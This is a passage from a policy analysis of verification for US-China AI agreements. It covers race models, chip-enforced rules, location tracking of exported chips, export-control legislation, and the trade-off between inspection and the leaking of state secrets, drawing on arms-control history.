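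The shortest workable window rises from 6.89 months to about 49. With a 12-month window, an agreement is possible only if a unit of monitoring costs about 6.6 or less, roughly a quarter of the original price. A leader who expected more than two-thirds of the control from a race would reject an equal split even if monitoring were free. If racing cost no more than pausing, an agreement would bring no gain, and no monitoring price would be low enough. The case for verification in a winner-take-all race therefore depends on governments believing that the race is dangerous, or at least ruinously expensive.

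### Chips that enforce the rules

One possible remedy is to make cheating difficult as well as visible. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor sealed in with each AI chip, which could both report on the chip's work and block forbidden work. Under such an agreement, the processors would, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the major parties. A state that left the agreement could not just put its existing chips to forbidden use. It would have to make new chips without the processor, which would give its rivals time to react.

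The danger is that one state finds a way around the device. Its own chips would then be unrestricted while its rivals' chips were still limited, and it could make this worse by refusing to sign updates its rivals need. If an agreement relies on verification alone, nothing restricts the victim's chips, so it can respond as soon as it detects cheating. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable for this reason.

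They make an exception for a race in which breaking the rules briefly could be decisive. If monitors reported violations almost immediately, a cheat might have only hours to win, and they consider winning that fast implausible at present. But reports come that quickly only from monitored chips. Chips in a secret building could run for months, and built-in rules wouldn't restrain them either if they lacked the device. In one variant, each chip would need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so a state that falsely reported a shipment lost could not use it for long unless it had broken the device.

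The rules would also be hard to write, because a chip would have to recognise a dangerous computation from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to check some things and that chips would still need tracking. Enforcement would therefore add to the work of verification researchers. Both approaches also need tamper-proof hardware, which is one of the least mature parts of the field.

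### Sharing with the laggard

A leader could also offer the follower something in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The follower might not trust a promise of money, because the leader could stop paying once it was safely ahead. With shared knowledge, the follower could resume racing if the leader broke its word. The bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring, so it could suit a period when verification tools are still crude.

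When the rewards of winning are high, as they are here, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is very far behind presumably can't credibly threaten to race, and one that is very close has too good a chance of winning to give it up. Sharing also narrows the gap. In Gan's model, shared technology that strengthened the follower's own research would leave less time to respond to a breakout. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives a reason to accept some narrowing. Between very hostile rivals, a follower close behind cuts corners on safety, and the danger to both can fall if it catches up.

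States don't reliably share safety technology, even when sharing it would make both sides safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that the United States withheld complex nuclear safety and security technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared it with Russia. AI may allow more limited forms of sharing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader could place a model on the follower's secure chips so that the follower could use it privately but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. That might answer China's objection to permanent second place, if the follower trusted the hardware.

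### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a threat instead of a payment. They argue that states will threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres, and that these threats will deter states from seeking it. A state too far behind to win the race could still make this threat, which directly answers the claim that a follower can't retaliate.

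In the version of Gan's game without shared danger, a cheat who is caught returns to an ordinary race worth 1.9. If sabotage left the cheat with nothing instead, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating, down from 67 per cent. Monitoring could then cost almost three times as much and still support an agreement.

To carry out a threat of sabotage, a state has to know where its rival's project is and how far along it is. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is a month or three years from producing a decisive system. A government planning a breakout would not let inspectors in, so sabotage deterrence needs evidence that a state can collect without permission. Network taps and sealed rooms help much less because they require the rival's consent.

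Errors would also do far more harm. A false alarm under an ordinary agreement might restart a race, but here it could lead to an attack on a nuclear power, which is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman want to avoid by not racing. Gan also cites work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A state could protect itself by burying its data centres, spreading them out or improving its cyber defences.

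Aarne and Petrie describe a version that requires no bombing, in which each bloc could refuse to renew the licences for much of the other's AI hardware. A follower could use this veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But the leader would have to install the licensing mechanism on its hardware while it was still ahead.

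## What does the research yield if no agreement is ever signed?

Governments and companies already use some verification tools, although no state has agreed to limit its AI. The best developed is software that reports a chip's location. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions, and American officials want to know where exported chips end up. They want this information to keep the United States ahead of China, so demand for it doesn't depend on a treaty.

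### Tracing smuggled chips

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The number is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. If all those chips were as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could reach 10^27 operations, the loosest cap in the treaty drafts, in a little over two months.

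Inspectors can visit the buyers, but they can be fooled. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that real servers went to China and non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers took their place. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

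CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating chips and found that only physical inspection and timing a chip's replies to servers in known places were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timing would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. $12.5 million is roughly the price of a few dozen AI servers.

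Timing works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't locate chips in transit. A smuggler could also stop a stolen chip from replying instead of faking its location. American officials would then know that the chip was missing, but not where it was.

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025 that would require checks on exported chips, is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

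The Act may demand less than its supporters hope. The first version gave exporters 180 days to adopt location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the Commerce Department a year to impose its requirements. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text passed in committee in March lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be unannounced. The law could therefore take effect without any chip reporting its location. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* that carrying out the law would cost the government $12 million by 2031.

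In March the chip industry's American trade association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

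Nvidia now has a location-verification product. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update that customers could install themselves. On 30 November 2026, three days before senators questioned its chief executive about smuggling, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, and the signed reports work only on its two newest generations of chip, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

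There is little evidence of how accurate the timing method is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that engineers have shown it works on H100 chips. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a test of its own software on chips in known places. CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, says about 50 miles.

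Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually good enough for export controls, because the main question is which country the chip is in. Verifying a treaty would take much more. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles, so a chip moved from an audited data centre to a hidden building ten miles away would still seem to be in place. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it.

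Customers want the tool mainly because it may help them buy chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped get his customers approved. Other vendors have noticed the same demand. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a service the company already sells to other regulated industries. These products exist because of export law, and much of their market would disappear if Washington relaxed the controls.

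Tracing chips helps the leading side stay ahead, so it is worth most to a government that has already decided to race, whether in a prisoner's dilemma or for a winner-take-all prize. If both sides would prefer restraint, the benefit is less direct. A record of where chips are would give negotiators a starting inventory, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a chance to test mechanisms that a later agreement could use.

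### Why China would not accept Nvidia's word

China already treats tracking in American chips as a security problem. At the end of July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

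The regulator offered no technical proof of a backdoor in its statement, but it had some reason to suspect American tracking. Within days a senior American official confirmed that the government was looking at software or physical changes to make chips easier to track, as Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. Later that month Reuters revealed that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, a report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Those devices were not part of the chips' design, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

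Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act can't be read as requiring a kill switch. Even if China believed both statements, it would still have a reason to reject Nvidia's reports as evidence under a treaty.

Suppose China wanted to confirm that American chips had stayed in their declared data centres. Nvidia designs the chips, runs the servers that time the chips' replies, and has to obey American law. If Washington ordered it to issue false reports, a Chinese inspector would have no way to tell. The reports are therefore poor evidence for China, although they are good evidence for the American government, which has power over Nvidia.

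The United States would have a different problem checking chips in China, where the Chinese government controls the building and could take its time attacking the chips. A chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone with physical access may be able to extract that key and use it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, but has tested the idea only on a small scale. Huawei's chips wouldn't run Nvidia's software.

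Location reports would be useful to both sides only if each side could at least inspect the code, run some of the timing servers and check how the keys got onto the chips. American export law gives Nvidia no reason to offer China any of this.

### Other buyers

AI companies have their own reasons to protect model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips, which could let an outsider confirm how many chips were working together and also make the weights harder to steal during training. A tap that records all outgoing traffic could help too, since a frontier model's file is large enough to stand out. Companies have reason to want this protection in any race, but it matters most in a winner-take-all race, where one theft could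 wipe out the leader's advantage. The paper describes what engineers could build, not equipment that companies have bought.

Customers might pay to know which model answered them. A provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper version, and Karvonen and colleagues' method could detect the switch. Some customers also need to know where the work was done, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that chip location could help cloud users confirm that they comply with local data laws. These uses don't depend on rivalry between states, so their value is the same in all three races.

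The evidence of demand is mixed. Harack describes confidential computing as an industry standard that many major hardware companies support, so there is clearly demand for private computing. But neither he nor Amodo names a customer who pays to have a sample of a model's answers re-run.

Regulators could use the same tools to enforce domestic law. A 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in 2025. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A reporting requirement creates demand for verification only if the regulator requires more than a signed statement. Harack thinks companies would also benefit, because they could use one set of equipment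 to show that they comply with company standards, national law and international agreements.

Chipmakers might want to monitor how customers use their chips. Nvidia sells cheaper chips for gaming, and some buyers have connected large numbers of them to train AI, in breach of its terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that monitoring would let the company keep the gaming and AI markets separate. Customers would have little reason to want this monitoring.

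Competing AI companies can face a trust dilemma too, and could use verification to reassure one another. Harack argues that an accident at one company could put the others' future at risk, so all of them might accept common safety rules if nobody could secretly break them. The closest thing to a trial is a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack says they could apply the approach at scale today. But the demonstration included only one frontier developer, so it didn't test whether two competitors would accept the arrangement. Amodo also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, which suggests no large buyer has yet specified what it wants.

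Governments are more likely to pay for intelligence on rivals than for any other by-product of this research, but much of that intelligence doesn't need new hardware. Epoch AI uses indictments and news reports to estimate the amount of smuggled compute. It bases one estimate on evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and another on evidence of vendors reselling them in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates can be compared. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has mapped routes through Chinese universities and South-East Asia and examined the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

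Such work could be useful in every kind of race. It could let a government that prefers restraint see that its rival isn't racing, help expose a breakout, or locate the project that a state would threaten to sabotage. It also applies directly to the weakest part of verification, finding undeclared chips.

### Which parts need an agreement?

Amodo distinguishes general-purpose verification tools from those tied to a single claim. A funder could also ask whether anyone would buy a component if there were no treaty. The table sorts the main components by this second question.

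| Component | Use without an agreement | Likely buyer | What rival states would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Tracing smuggled chips | Chipmakers and exporters, under legal pressure | Accuracy to one building, and keys both sides trust |
| Tamper evidence | Spotting opened or swapped servers | Exporters, AI companies | Seals that hold against the building's owner |
| Secure logging | Investigating thefts, passing audits | AI and cloud companies | Proof that the log leaves nothing out |
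| Recomputation | Checking which model answered | Large customers, regulators | Machines that both sides accept |
| Secure erasure | Proving that a client's data is gone | Cloud customers | Proof that there is no undeclared memory |
| Jointly trusted data centre | None so far | Nobody | A site, guards and hardware that both accept |
| Inspection protocols between rivals | None | Nobody | Agreed rules on access, notice and secrecy |
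| Private disclosure to a rival state | None | Nobody | A way to release a verdict and nothing else |

The last three rows do have rough civilian counterparts. American officials already inspect foreign data centres, and the OpenMined demonstration let organisations learn from one another's data without seeing it. But only the United States conducts these export inspections, and it can refuse to sell to anyone who won't admit its inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, to prove that the chips are still in the country. A Malaysian cloud company might agree in order to keep its supply. China would have no such reason to send its own chips to the Americans, so negotiators would have to design a procedure that both governments could impose on each other.

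### What does public money add?

The by-products are a good reason to expect verification research to be useful, but a weaker reason for a government or charity to fund it, because a grant for a tool adds little if a company would have built it anyway.

Suppose better location software would be worth $100 million to its users and has a 90 per cent chance of appearing without a subsidy. A grant that guaranteed it would add $10 million of expected value. Suppose also that a design for a jointly trusted data centre would be worth $1 billion if the United States and China signed an agreement and nothing otherwise, and that no company will pay for it. If the chance of an agreement is 5 per cent, funding the design adds $50 million of expected value. If the chance is 1 per cent, it adds $10 million, the same as the software. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why by-products alone don't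 justify public funding for the research. The parts that markets neglect most are also the parts whose value depends most on an agreement.

One reply is that markets don't fully supply the general parts either, because companies rarely build products to withstand a state. Harack makes this point about confidential computing, and it also applies to chip location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware checks, rates timing software as feasible in the near term but says versions with strong tamper resistance need more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the chip's built-in software) is probably not secure enough, so a strong location check could require new chips.

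Even without a treaty, stronger versions of the general parts would have some buyers. AI companies worry about theft by foreign intelligence services, and chipmakers might gain customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could reliably see what chips were doing, they would have less need to extend export controls to more countries. Rolling back existing controls would be harder, because regulators might need extremely high confidence first.

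But most security products protect a building's owner from outsiders, while verification equipment has to work when the owner is the suspect and has years of private access to it. A lock that keeps spies out of a data centre doesn't stop the operator from opening the racks. Confidential computing is a partial exception, since it protects a customer's data from the cloud company that holds the machines, but current versions are weak against physical attack.

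Export enforcement has needs closest to those of a treaty, because the person holding the chip may be the smuggler. Hardened location reports and tamper evidence therefore have the strongest case for public funding that doesn't rely on a treaty. The obvious sponsor is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even that wouldn't fully close its resource gap. They recommend methods that private companies can carry out within about a year using existing technology, which would leave the slower work on tamper-proof hardware to another funder.

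## Can better verification make agreement harder or rivals less secure?

Monitoring equipment that shows a state is keeping its promises can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival. Research that only made monitoring more powerful might therefore make a treaty harder to reach, even though it could help an export inspector investigate a suspected smuggler.

### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because the monitoring that would catch violations can also make the watched state less secure. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it with spies and satellites. The watched state can also let in inspectors, who are more likely to catch a violation but may learn things that would help the watcher in a war or an arms race.

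An agreement therefore needs a high enough chance of detection to deter cheating. But its inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or race than keep the agreement.

The floor is the lowest chance of catching a violation in time that will still deter cheating. The ceiling is the highest chance that the watched state can allow without endangering itself. Any level between the two can support an agreement, but if the floor is above the ceiling, no level can.

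With Gan's payoffs, the floor on the chance of detection is 32 per cent at the start of the pause. If satellites and spies already give a 40 per cent chance, nobody needs inspectors. If they give only 10 per cent, the watched state has to admit inspectors. An agreement is then possible if that state can safely let the chance of detection rise to 50 per cent, but not if it can safely go only to 25.

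If inspections leaked nothing, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. But Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheater makes only modest progress before its rival can react, so the result doesn't apply to a race in which any lead is decisive.

Iraq is their clearest case of a country that could not safely allow enough inspection to prove its compliance. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded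 in 2003.

A state may also want to hide how little it has. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would expose what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Naval treaties were easier because spies could count battleships under construction, so no inspector had to enter a shipyard. A government that is behind in AI might similarly worry that inspections of its data centres would expose how little it has.

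The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make compliance checkable while exposing fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see sensitive American factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile coming out was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials judged the remaining risk acceptable. The sensor was only part of the reason the two sides could agree, since Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

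Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and officials worried about leakage in all of them. It is harder to show that agreements would have followed without that worry. Their claim that the Iraq war would not have happened without it is especially hard to support, because the US government wanted Saddam gone.

### Where AI data centres fall

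Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more other secrets an inspector might see.

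| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties face few information problems | Warships and aircraft: treaties rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear materials: treaties need intrusive inspections, and states accept them | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system.

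AI data centres seem to belong in the dead zone too. A large one is easy to recognise from above, but its chips can do either permitted or forbidden work. Integration is also high. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a single training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are.

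Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", but they are writing about AI inside military systems. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so their cases include nothing like an AI data centre. Harack and colleagues agree that rules for AI weapons would be very hard to verify, even after five years of work, but are much more hopeful about data centres. Vaynman and Volpe also hold monitoring methods constant, whereas verification research is meant to change them.

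Technologies can also enter or leave the dead zone. Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when the same spacecraft became able to repair or sabotage another satellite. Missiles became easier to control at about the same time. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the success. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart.

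These explanations suggest different research on AI. If better satellites made the difference, a funder should pay for sensors. If the rockets did, the funder should also pay for data centres that are easier to check, such as inference sites with connections too slow for a large training run. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would expose fewer secrets to inspectors.

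### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks AI could make the conflict between transparency and security grow worse during negotiations. His argument runs in a loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring data will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what it hands over.
2. With less data, its rival can't rule out a violation.
3. Politicians and officials in the rival country, whose consent the agreement needs, point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard.
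4. The stricter standard requires more access, which increases the first government's fear.

Suppose China offers monthly totals of the computing done at each site. American officials object that a company could split one forbidden run among several sites, and ask for a record of every job. Those records would show which projects China's laboratories consider most important, so China offers less. The demands can also spread beyond compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data too, and checking algorithms would require inspectors to examine the research itself.

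Parts of this loop have happened before. Washington kept asking Iraq for more access, and Iraq kept refusing. But the United States broke the loop in the missile talks by accepting a lower standard of verification. The loop is still a prediction for AI, because no two governments have yet negotiated over access to data centres.

Better analysis tools can expose a host's secrets faster. Software that finds a forbidden training run in power readings might also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. A hypothetical example shows when such software helps. Suppose inspectors need a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. Each site they visit adds 5 percentage points to that chance and uses up 2 units of the host's secrecy. The host can spare 10 units, so it will open five sites, which gives inspectors only a 25 per cent chance.

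New software then raises the gain in detection from each site to 8 percentage points. If it also raises the loss of secrecy per site to 5 units, the host will open only two sites, and the chance of detection will fall to 16 per cent. If the loss rises only to 2.5 units, the host will open four sites, and the chance will be 32 per cent. The software creates more room for agreement only if it improves detection proportionally more than it improves spying.

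Daley points out that the host must also consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with future systems. The host can't know what software its rival will have later, so a design that keeps the readings in the building protects it better than a promise that today's readings are too coarse to reveal anything.

### Trusting a weak check

A government may overestimate how well a check works. Suppose it is 50 per cent sure that its rival is complying, and honest states pass the check 95 per cent of the time. If the government believes that the check catches 90 per cent of cheats, a pass raises its trust to about 90 per cent. If the check really catches only half, the right figure is about 66 per cent. A government that needed 80 per cent trust before holding back would then do so by mistake.

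Outsiders first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, then overestimated them. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and the truth came out only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Once American analysts knew how well Iraq could hide things, they stopped treating a lack of evidence as reassuring. In 2002 they concluded, mostly by assumption, that Iraq was still running programmes it had suspended years earlier.

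A very precise check on declared AI sites could distract attention from undeclared ones. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of Cankaya's design, objected that a government could work with its own companies to build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The reply was that this is a very important problem but outside the design's scope.

Governments may also overlook violations on purpose. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to avoid confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiations. Better sensors won't help where that is true, but research can reduce technical errors by measuring how much a check misses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute? (2026)*, for example, studies the limits of power readings as a check on hidden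 computing.

Publishing such limits also reveals them to potential cheats. This can remove a deterrent, because a weak check still deters a state that believes it works. But a government planning a breakout has good reason to test the equipment in private, so keeping the weaknesses secret is more likely to mislead the victim than the cheat.

### Using doubt to block a treaty

No instrument can determine how much risk a country should accept. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. Daley draws on a history by Nancy Gallagher to argue that opponents of arms control can exploit a real technical problem to demand a standard that no agreement could meet.

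One such problem was that a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the geology and construction would favour a country that cheated. Supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a country caught doing it. The science was uncertain enough to support both positions.

AI verification offers many opportunities for the same tactic. To guide researchers, Baker and colleagues list 11 unsolved technical problems in chips, network taps and sensors. A treaty opponent could cite that list as proof that verification is impossible. Research adds problems to the list when it uncovers new ways to cheat, though it also solves some.

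Coe and Vaynman think domestic opponents of a treaty succeed in blocking it mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would be unsafe for the country that admits the inspectors. If so, inspections that reveal fewer secrets would also weaken the opposition. But if opponents have other reasons to reject a treaty, they will look for another objection.

Daley's remedy is to test doubtful claims jointly before negotiating positions harden. The two sides would agree in advance on what to assume a cheat can do, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and report the uncertainty. For sensitive tests, a panel trusted by both sides could publish its conclusions but keep the methods secret so that cheats can't learn from them. Any demand for more access would then have to be based on a tested result.

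Research can remove particular doubts. With Cankaya's exact re-runs, for example, an operator whose answers don't match can no longer blame rounding. Exact re-runs also close a possible leak, because someone could otherwise hide a secret message in small variations that nobody can check.

Joint tests can't persuade people who distrust the panel, as Daley admits. But they would make it harder to raise an objection again once engineers from both countries have examined it.

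### Monitoring one's own citizens

Verification equipment may also give a government more power at home. Baker and colleagues warn that, without restraint, it could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation, and centralise information and power. They also note that better lie detectors might help inspectors interview staff but would be open to abuse.

Cankaya's design leaves the operator with a labelled archive of the site's traffic, including customers' conversations if the site runs a chatbot. A government that could compel the operator to hand over the archive would learn what people had asked. Criminals might want it too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge? (2026)* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek left a database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet.

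There is less evidence for this harm than for leakage between states. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows that an intelligence service will exploit a monitoring system for other purposes, but the target was a foreign government. None of these works documents AI verification equipment being used for domestic surveillance, which is unsurprising because hardly any of it is in use.

Researchers have proposed some safeguards. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to jobs that use thousands of chips for months, which would not affect most companies and individuals. Where a device can also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Daley would limit how long anyone keeps the data, but then a verifier who becomes suspicious in June can't re-run work from January if the operator deleted the traffic in March.

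The same tools could also restrain governments. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* suggests using them to confirm that a surveillance system targets only people named in warrants. A government would first have to agree to the check, and the governments most likely to abuse their powers have the least reason to agree.

### Controlling what leaves the building

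Daley's main answer to leakage is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's tap does part of this by sending the operator the same hashes it sends the verifier.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI (2026)* describes a small working prototype in which a private AI service has to show its user any report before sending it to the provider. The researchers captured what the service sent and found that it matched what the user had seen. But the prototype relies on confidential computing, so rival states would still have to trust the chips.

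If only pass-or-fail verdicts leave the building, each can reveal at most one bit of information, so 10,000 verdicts carry no more than about 200 words of text. Nobody could smuggle out a model that fills several terabytes that way. A few bits can still matter if they show which site does military work. The timing of the checks may also reveal something, such as when a site is busiest.

Disclosures that look harmless one by one can together expose a secret. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that handle people's personal files, and proposes budgets for leakage. A treaty could borrow the idea by limiting what all the checks at a site may reveal in a year, instead of judging each check separately.

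Leakage is hard to measure. For language models that disclose secrets, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage (2026)* distinguishes finding one prompt that causes a leak from showing that every allowed prompt keeps the risk within a limit. Failing to find a prompt that leaks doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, failing to find an inspector's question that would reveal a secret doesn't prove that no allowed question would.

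Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He considers the method useful but doesn't think it shows that a whole treaty system could protect secrets from a hostile state. A rival could combine the verdicts with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records, and no rule about the monitoring equipment can prevent that.

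Another option is a neutral body that sees everything and reports only whether each state complies. Both states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would instead have its technical body pass on all its information unfiltered, including monitoring data and inspection results. That prevents the body from covering up a violation, but every secret its inspectors learn would also reach the rival.

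If a check leaked nothing important, refusing it would be stronger evidence of a violation. Iraq had a reason to refuse inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. A state would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse a check that it could examine fully and that released only a verdict. But this inference is only as strong as the evidence that the check is safe, and the state that refuses may know of a leak that its accuser has missed.

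### Research that widens the room for agreement

The safest investments increase how much checking states can accept. They include sealed rooms that release only verdicts, measurements of what those verdicts reveal over time, and data centres that keep commercial work apart from military work. Baker drew a similar priority from the history of nuclear arms control, naming secure and affordable checks that protect privacy as one of the two main preparations for an AI treaty. Joint tests of ways to cheat also help, because they can keep states from demanding more checking each time someone imagines a new trick.

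Tools that extract as much as possible from detailed monitoring data are more likely to make agreement harder, unless their designers can show that the data reveal little beyond whether a country is complying. The same is true of sensors that record more than a treaty requires, and of monitoring devices that one government could use to switch off another's chips.

Better satellites and intelligence gathering can make inspections unnecessary, and the watched state can't refuse this kind of monitoring. But they also help a rival choose targets for sabotage, which gives the watched state a reason to hide its data centres better.

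The value of reducing leakage also depends on the kind of race. In a trust dilemma, neither side much wants to exploit what its inspectors learn, so both can tolerate more leakage, and crude checks may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would use an advantage if it could, so leakage matters more. In a winner-take-all race, each side needs the most reliable detection but can tolerate the least leakage, because a single stolen model could decide the outcome. A monitor that detects more without leaking less therefore helps least in this kind of race.

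## Has verification research come before political will, or followed it?

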